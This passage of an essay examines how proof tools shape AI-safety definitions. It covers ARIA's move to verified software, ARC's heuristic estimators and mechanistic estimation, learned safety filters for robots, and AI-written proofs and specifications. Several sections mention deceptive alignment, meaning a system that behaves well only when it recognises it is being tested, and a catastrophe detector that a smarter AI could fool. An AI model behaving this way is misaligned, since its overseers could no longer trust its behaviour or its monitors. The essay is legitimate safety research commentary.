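ARIA's move away from physical systems looks at first like a streetlight effect, in which people search where the light is best. Proofs about software already work. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components held up when teams of experts attacked them, including in a helicopter that carried people. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, now runs ARIA. One of Dalrymple's reasons for the change is faster feedback, which is much like choosing a place to search because the light is better. Better tools should also let researchers move closer to the original concern, but ARIA expected much better tools and still moved away from physical systems.

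But the need for secure software is real. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that AI testing found more than 1,300 weaknesses in 18 government departments, although, because testing found them, this is evidence of the danger more than of the need for proofs. ARIA also did not invent the concern to justify the technique. The 2024 framework identified critical infrastructure as an important use and said that partial successes in cybersecurity would be worthwhile even if the most ambitious plans failed. Ammann made a longer case for verified software in early 2025, months before the programme changed course.

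ARIA cites open models and the lack of an international agreement. These are good reasons to protect likely targets, and they would be just as good if proofs about software were difficult. But they don't explain why ARIA chose software over power stations, or proofs over other kinds of protection. ARIA justifies those choices by speed and by what the technique can do.

Ammann's argument for proofs is that an AI system that finds bugs is as useful to attackers as to defenders, whereas software that provably has no exploitable bugs might end the contest between them. It may not, because attackers have already broken into some verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. Proofs have also been too laborious for large programs. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA treats it as an open question whether AI can extend proofs to critical industrial software quickly enough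 to matter.

ARIA's testing of the results is the best evidence that this is more than a streetlight effect. According to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks teams to state their threat models and assumptions, and a separate partner then attacks each system they verify. If a specification leaves out something important, the attackers have a reason to find it. Cryptographers improved their definitions this way, but researchers who certify robustness within norm balls have no equivalent process.

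The change still narrows the original goal. That goal was to find a way to use an AI system that might itself be dangerous, and protecting software from attack is only part of that. In his comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds welcomed better software security but called it "not really an AI safety agenda", later adding that it could be part of one. Others replied that AI companies need secure computers to stop people from stealing their models, and that researchers need them to contain AI systems they don't trust. Among ARIA's new projects, the work on containing AI agents is the closest to the original goal.

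ARIA's decision to put software first seems to be both a sensible change of priorities and a shift towards problems where proof is easier. ARIA had good reasons for it, but the second round of physical applications it would have funded was also the most direct test of whether the framework works outside a computer. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that a moderately good discovery can keep people from looking for a better one, and secure software is valuable enough to have that effect.

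That will depend on what ARIA does next. Its theorists are still working on a language for systems with continuous, random and physical behaviour, and Ammann names energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. The programme ends in late 2027, and in May 2026 Ammann had not decided whether to invite another round of applications before then.

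## What happens to the definitions when proof tools change?

If the available proof tools determine which safety properties people define, new tools should lead to new definitions. Earlier cases are mixed. Many researchers who certify image classifiers kept using straight-line distance when their methods changed, while those who wanted global robustness built a new tool to verify it. Bigger changes in the tools are a better test. In recent years, some researchers have given up certainty in favour of well-founded estimates, others have extended a technique from control theory to failures visible only in camera images, and AI has made proofs much easier to produce.

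### Good guesses in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation led by Paul Christiano, is concerned about AI systems that behave well in every test and then do something disastrous in a rare situation. A system might behave well only because it recognises that it is in training, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Testing is little help when disasters are so rare that the tests will probably not trigger one, and nobody knows how to prove that a large trained network will never cause one.

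In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for something between testing and proof. Mathematicians often make good guesses about things they can't prove by multiplying the probabilities of two events when they know of no connection between them, then revising the answer when someone points one out.

The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. The question is how often x and x + 2 are both prime.

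1. Presume independence. Both are prime about one time in 13.8 × 13.8, or one in 191.
2. Correct for even numbers. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general. The estimate doubles to one in 95.
3. Correct for multiples of 3. Under independence, 3 would divide neither number with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In fact this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability 1/3. The estimate therefore shrinks by a factor of (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4, to one in 127.

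Similar corrections for 5, 7 and the other primes bring the estimate to about one in 145. If we apply the same method to all numbers up to a million, we expect about 8,250 twin prime pairs, and the true number is 8,169. The argument also implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody could prove when Christiano and colleagues were writing.

Such an estimate can also be completely wrong. Step 1 works equally well for x and x + 1, and it predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime. But one of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Somebody has to notice this separately, because nothing in the estimate shows the error.

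Christiano and colleagues wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. It should respond as soon as someone supplies a relevant argument, whereas a logical inductor, which also assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, has guarantees that apply only in the long run. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change an estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties and could state two of them only informally, including the presumption of independence.

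Such an estimator could be used to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that classifies an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold. If each has a probability of one in a million, and someone who has studied the system knows that they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ random tests, but estimating the three conditions separately would take only about three million. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true chance is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

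The other use was to notice when a system gives a good-looking answer for an unusual reason. A security system might report no intruder because the building is empty, or because somebody has covered the camera. ARC calls the second case a mechanistic anomaly. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced an interview with Mark Xu by describing the hope of using heuristic arguments to define such anomalies mathematically.

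### A definition with one word missing

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. It states that for any type of network, there is a method of estimating the average output that

- takes no longer than running the network on a random sample of inputs,
- is at least as accurate as the average of that sample, and
- is mechanistic.

The method also receives an explanation of the network's structure. In the first version of the principle, this explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed that loophole by requiring accurate estimates for a range of randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people and may be as long as the network itself.

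The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, it means the method must never assume that inputs it hasn't examined behave like those it has. Suppose the structure of a function of 20 bits, which has about a million possible inputs, suggests an average output of 0, but the function returns 1 for each of the 100 inputs someone tries. A sampling method estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic method changes its estimate only for the 100 inputs it has checked and keeps 0 for the rest, so it estimates the average as about 0.0001 until someone supplies a reason for the pattern. This is sensible for a system that may have learned to look good whenever people are watching, though it seems perverse for an ordinary function.

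The best result so far is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP is a simple kind of neural network. Like bound propagation, their method works through the network layer by layer, but it passes on averages, variances, correlations and more complicated statistics instead of guaranteed ranges. They proved that for wide enough networks with random weights, and for small enough errors, it needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

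With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is nearly useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695, but the new method also worked well on these rare events. It estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than one in 5,695 with a typical error of under 30%.

In one respect, giving up proof brought the definition closer to the original concern. Local robustness covers only small changes to one picture, while ARC wants to know how likely a system is to cause a catastrophe on any input it might receive. But the theorems cover only networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything and so can't deceive anyone. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, describes how the team moved to these simpler networks after studying language models. They seem to have made the change because the simpler networks were easier to analyse.

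In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) defends the choice to study random networks by comparing it to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case because every network starts out with random weights. The next step would be to track the structure that training adds, which he expects to be much harder. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

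ARC keeps track of what its deliberate simplifications leave out. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, reports that work on mechanistic anomalies is mostly set aside for now because nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. The author considers the question of what an AI system should be aligned to the most neglected part of the plan. ARC also lacks a reliable catastrophe detector. It suggests building one out of other AI models but admits that a smarter system could fool it. Until someone solves that problem, "catastrophe" in these estimates means whatever the detector flags.

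Researchers have made most progress on the part of the problem that they could state precisely. Whether this is a good starting point or a detour depends on what trained networks are like. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that the plan rests on two bets: that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. He thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than a 50% chance. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and adds that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

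### From collisions to spills

Reachability analysis is a technique from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. It starts with a function f that describes how the machine moves, so that action a in state s leads to the state f(s, a). Someone then marks the failures with a margin ℓ(s), which is negative in a failure state and otherwise shows how far away failure is. From these, one computes

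V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }.

V(s) is the smallest margin the machine will have from now on if it always takes the best action. If V(s) is negative, the machine will fail whatever it does.

Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall. Each second it can raise or lower its speed by one metre per second, and it then moves for a second at the new speed. The margin is its distance from the wall. At 3 metres per second, full braking carries it 2 metres in the first second and 1 metre in the next, and then it stops. So at a distance of 4 metres, V is 4 − 3 = 1 and the cart can stop in time. At 2 metres, V is −1 and the cart can no longer avoid the wall, although it hasn't reached it yet.

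If V(s) is not negative, the machine is not in a failure state now, and some action leads to a next state where V is also not negative. The same reasoning applies at that state, so the machine can avoid failure forever. Engineers use this result to build a safety filter, which lets any controller operate the machine while V is positive and takes over when V reaches zero.

The technique suits collisions well because the margin can be a distance and f comes from the laws of motion. Positions and speeds also take few numbers to describe, which matters because the classical method computes V at every point of a grid. With 100 grid points for each number, a car described by two coordinates and a heading needs a million points, and a machine described by six numbers needs a trillion.

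*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) points out that people commonly equate robot safety with avoiding collisions. A kitchen robot should also not pour coffee so fast that it overflows, or pull out a mug so quickly that the other dishes fall. But it is very hard to write a formula for the distance from a spill, or to describe how a soft bag of sweets moves when a robot grabs it, so the tool had narrowed the practical meaning of "safe" to avoiding collisions.

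Nakamura and colleagues learned both missing parts from data. Their world model, a neural network, compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. Another network learns the margin from images labelled by whether they show a failure. The computer then approximates V by trying out actions inside the world model, so this stage requires no real spills.

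They first tested the method on an ordinary collision problem, where they could calculate the right answer. A simulated car started from 250 positions where it was possible to avoid an obstacle. The filter that used images succeeded from 240 of them, and one that was given the car's exact state succeeded from 246.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would have been the wrong specification. Over 50 runs, a red block fell 36% of the time without the filter and 20% with it, while the rate of successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, the filter detected at step 14 that the blocks were bound to fall, although they did not lie flat until step 28.

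Finally, they had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the robot spilled some. A badly trained controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. The filter didn't interfere with a good controller. It also worked for Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, perhaps because those bags are stiffer and the world model hadn't been trained on recordings of them moving.

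### What became of the guarantee

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the learned margin and the approximation of V can all be wrong. Even a perfect calculation of V would only ensure that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows how unrealistic such a representation can be. In an unfamiliar situation, a world model predicted that the robot would teleport from the edge of a failure to safety.

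Others have since added statistical guarantees. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses conformal calibration. The filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses those at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, one collects, say, 99 actions known to be unsafe and takes the fifth-lowest of their scores. If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and being accepted.

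This works for any score, even a useless one, but a poor score makes the filter refuse many safe actions. Mootz and colleagues therefore also measure how cautious the filter has to be because of the latent state. They group similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains 30 safe actions and one unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse all 31 to be sure of stopping the unsafe one. They call the share of safe actions in these mixed cells the overlap. In a navigation task, the design with the lowest overlap refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

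The 5% bound is much weaker than the classical guarantee. It covers one step, so the risk grows with each dangerous choice the robot faces. It also assumes that future unsafe actions resemble the collected ones, so a filter calibrated on Skittles would lose its guarantee with a bag of M&Ms. *When World Models Lie* (2026) instead adjusts a filter's caution as the robot observes the world model's errors. Its guarantee covers how often the allowance for error is large enough, which is only indirectly related to whether anything spills.

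The definition moved closer to what people want, since a spill matters in a kitchen even when nothing collides, but the guarantee was lost. Failure is also now defined by a network trained on people's labels rather than a written specification that can be inspected. If the network learned to recognise red sweets on a table instead of spilled sweets, nobody could discover this by reading a formula.

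### When proofs become cheap

Galois's *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a trade-off that people faced until recently when they wanted a computer to check a proof. Automatic solvers are fast and predictable enough for Amazon to run one a billion times a day to check security settings, but they accept only questions in a simple logical language. Interactive provers such as Lean can express almost any mathematics, but they are notoriously hard to use. The trade-off gave people a good reason to choose properties that an automatic solver could handle.

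AI is removing that reason. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the company's Claude model, working largely on its own, wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks the result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what computers can now formalise.

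A proof checker finds errors in proofs because it tests whether each step follows from earlier ones. It can't find an error in the statement to be proved, because it has nothing to compare the statement with. Suppose an engineer wants to show that the temperature in a reactor never exceeds a limit, and writes this in Lean as

limit − temperature ≥ 0.

If both quantities are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 300 − 500 is 0. The inequality is therefore true at every temperature. An AI prover would find a proof immediately, and Lean would correctly accept it, because the proof establishes exactly what the engineer wrote.

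Better provers tend to expose specifications that require too much. For example, if someone forgets to restrict Fermat's Last Theorem to positive numbers, the statement is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a good prover will find this counterexample. But specifications that require too little get through more easily than before. For safety, requiring too little is the worse mistake, because it leaves people with a valid proof that doesn't protect them.

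There is little risk that a formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem will fail to match the intended one, because the theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. Longer projects are harder to check. When members of the Lean community (2025) discussed a largely automated proof about the distribution of primes, one asked how its creators made sure that the Lean definitions and statements matched the human-written plan. A specification for a hospital robot would raise the same question, but there would be no textbook to compare it to.

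### Can AI write the specification too?

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, the largest test of AI-written verified programs, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models a formal specification and asked for a program and a proof that the program meets it. The results differed by programming language, but the test did not examine what happens to definitions when proof tools change.

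| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

These figures are from September 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. On a related test that required only proofs in Dafny, the best success rate had already risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding a plain-English description made no significant difference, probably because the models only had to satisfy the formal text, whether or not it matched the description.

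Writing the specification is a different task, and harder to score. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes it as translating an informal intention into precise conditions. The CLEVER benchmark tests this by asking a model to write a specification and prove it equivalent to one that the benchmark's designers supply. It also asks for a program, with proofs. When a model fails, it is often unclear whether it misunderstood the task, wrote a bad program or couldn't find a proof. Success shows only that two formal texts agree, so people still have to judge whether the designers' version expresses the intention.

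Another approach is to see whether a specification catches real mistakes. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. Every correct program meets the condition "the result is at least as large as every number in the list", but so does a program that always returns a billion, if the list contains only small numbers. The specification must also require the result to be in the list. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models wrote conditions of this kind for large Java projects with hundreds of known bugs. Their conditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an older automatic tool had missed. This was an early experiment with models such as GPT-4, which did clearly better than weaker ones, so current models would probably catch more. But the test needs a collection of known bugs like the ones programmers have for Java, and nobody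 has a comparable record of the ways a very capable AI system could cause a disaster.

When proofs take little effort to produce, it is easier to keep a demanding definition, but someone still has to write it. This is why the Safeguarded AI programme expects people to spend more of their effort on checking specifications. Easier proofs also create a new temptation to replace a vague idea with a formal one so that AI can work on it.

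ARC tried to replace its undefined word, "mechanistic", with a formal property. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjecture that some mechanistic method always does strictly better than sampling. With sampling, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on as the number of samples grows, and these terms add up to infinity. The conjecture was that a mechanistic method could always make the total finite. If so, ARC might have been able to set the undefined word aside and look for any method with a finite total, a purely formal property of the kind that AI systems are much better at working with.

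The replacement was imperfect even before anyone tested the conjecture, because some methods that aren't mechanistic would also often beat sampling, just by spreading their samples more evenly than chance. After the team had worked on the topic for about six months and was about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample that disproves a closely related conjecture and makes the main one very likely false. The team confirmed the counterexample in Lean.

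Hilton and colleagues had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. They now call this a strategic mistake, even given what they knew then, mainly because they could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem for them. The matching sampling principle still stands, and it still contains an undefined word. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work and writing, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.
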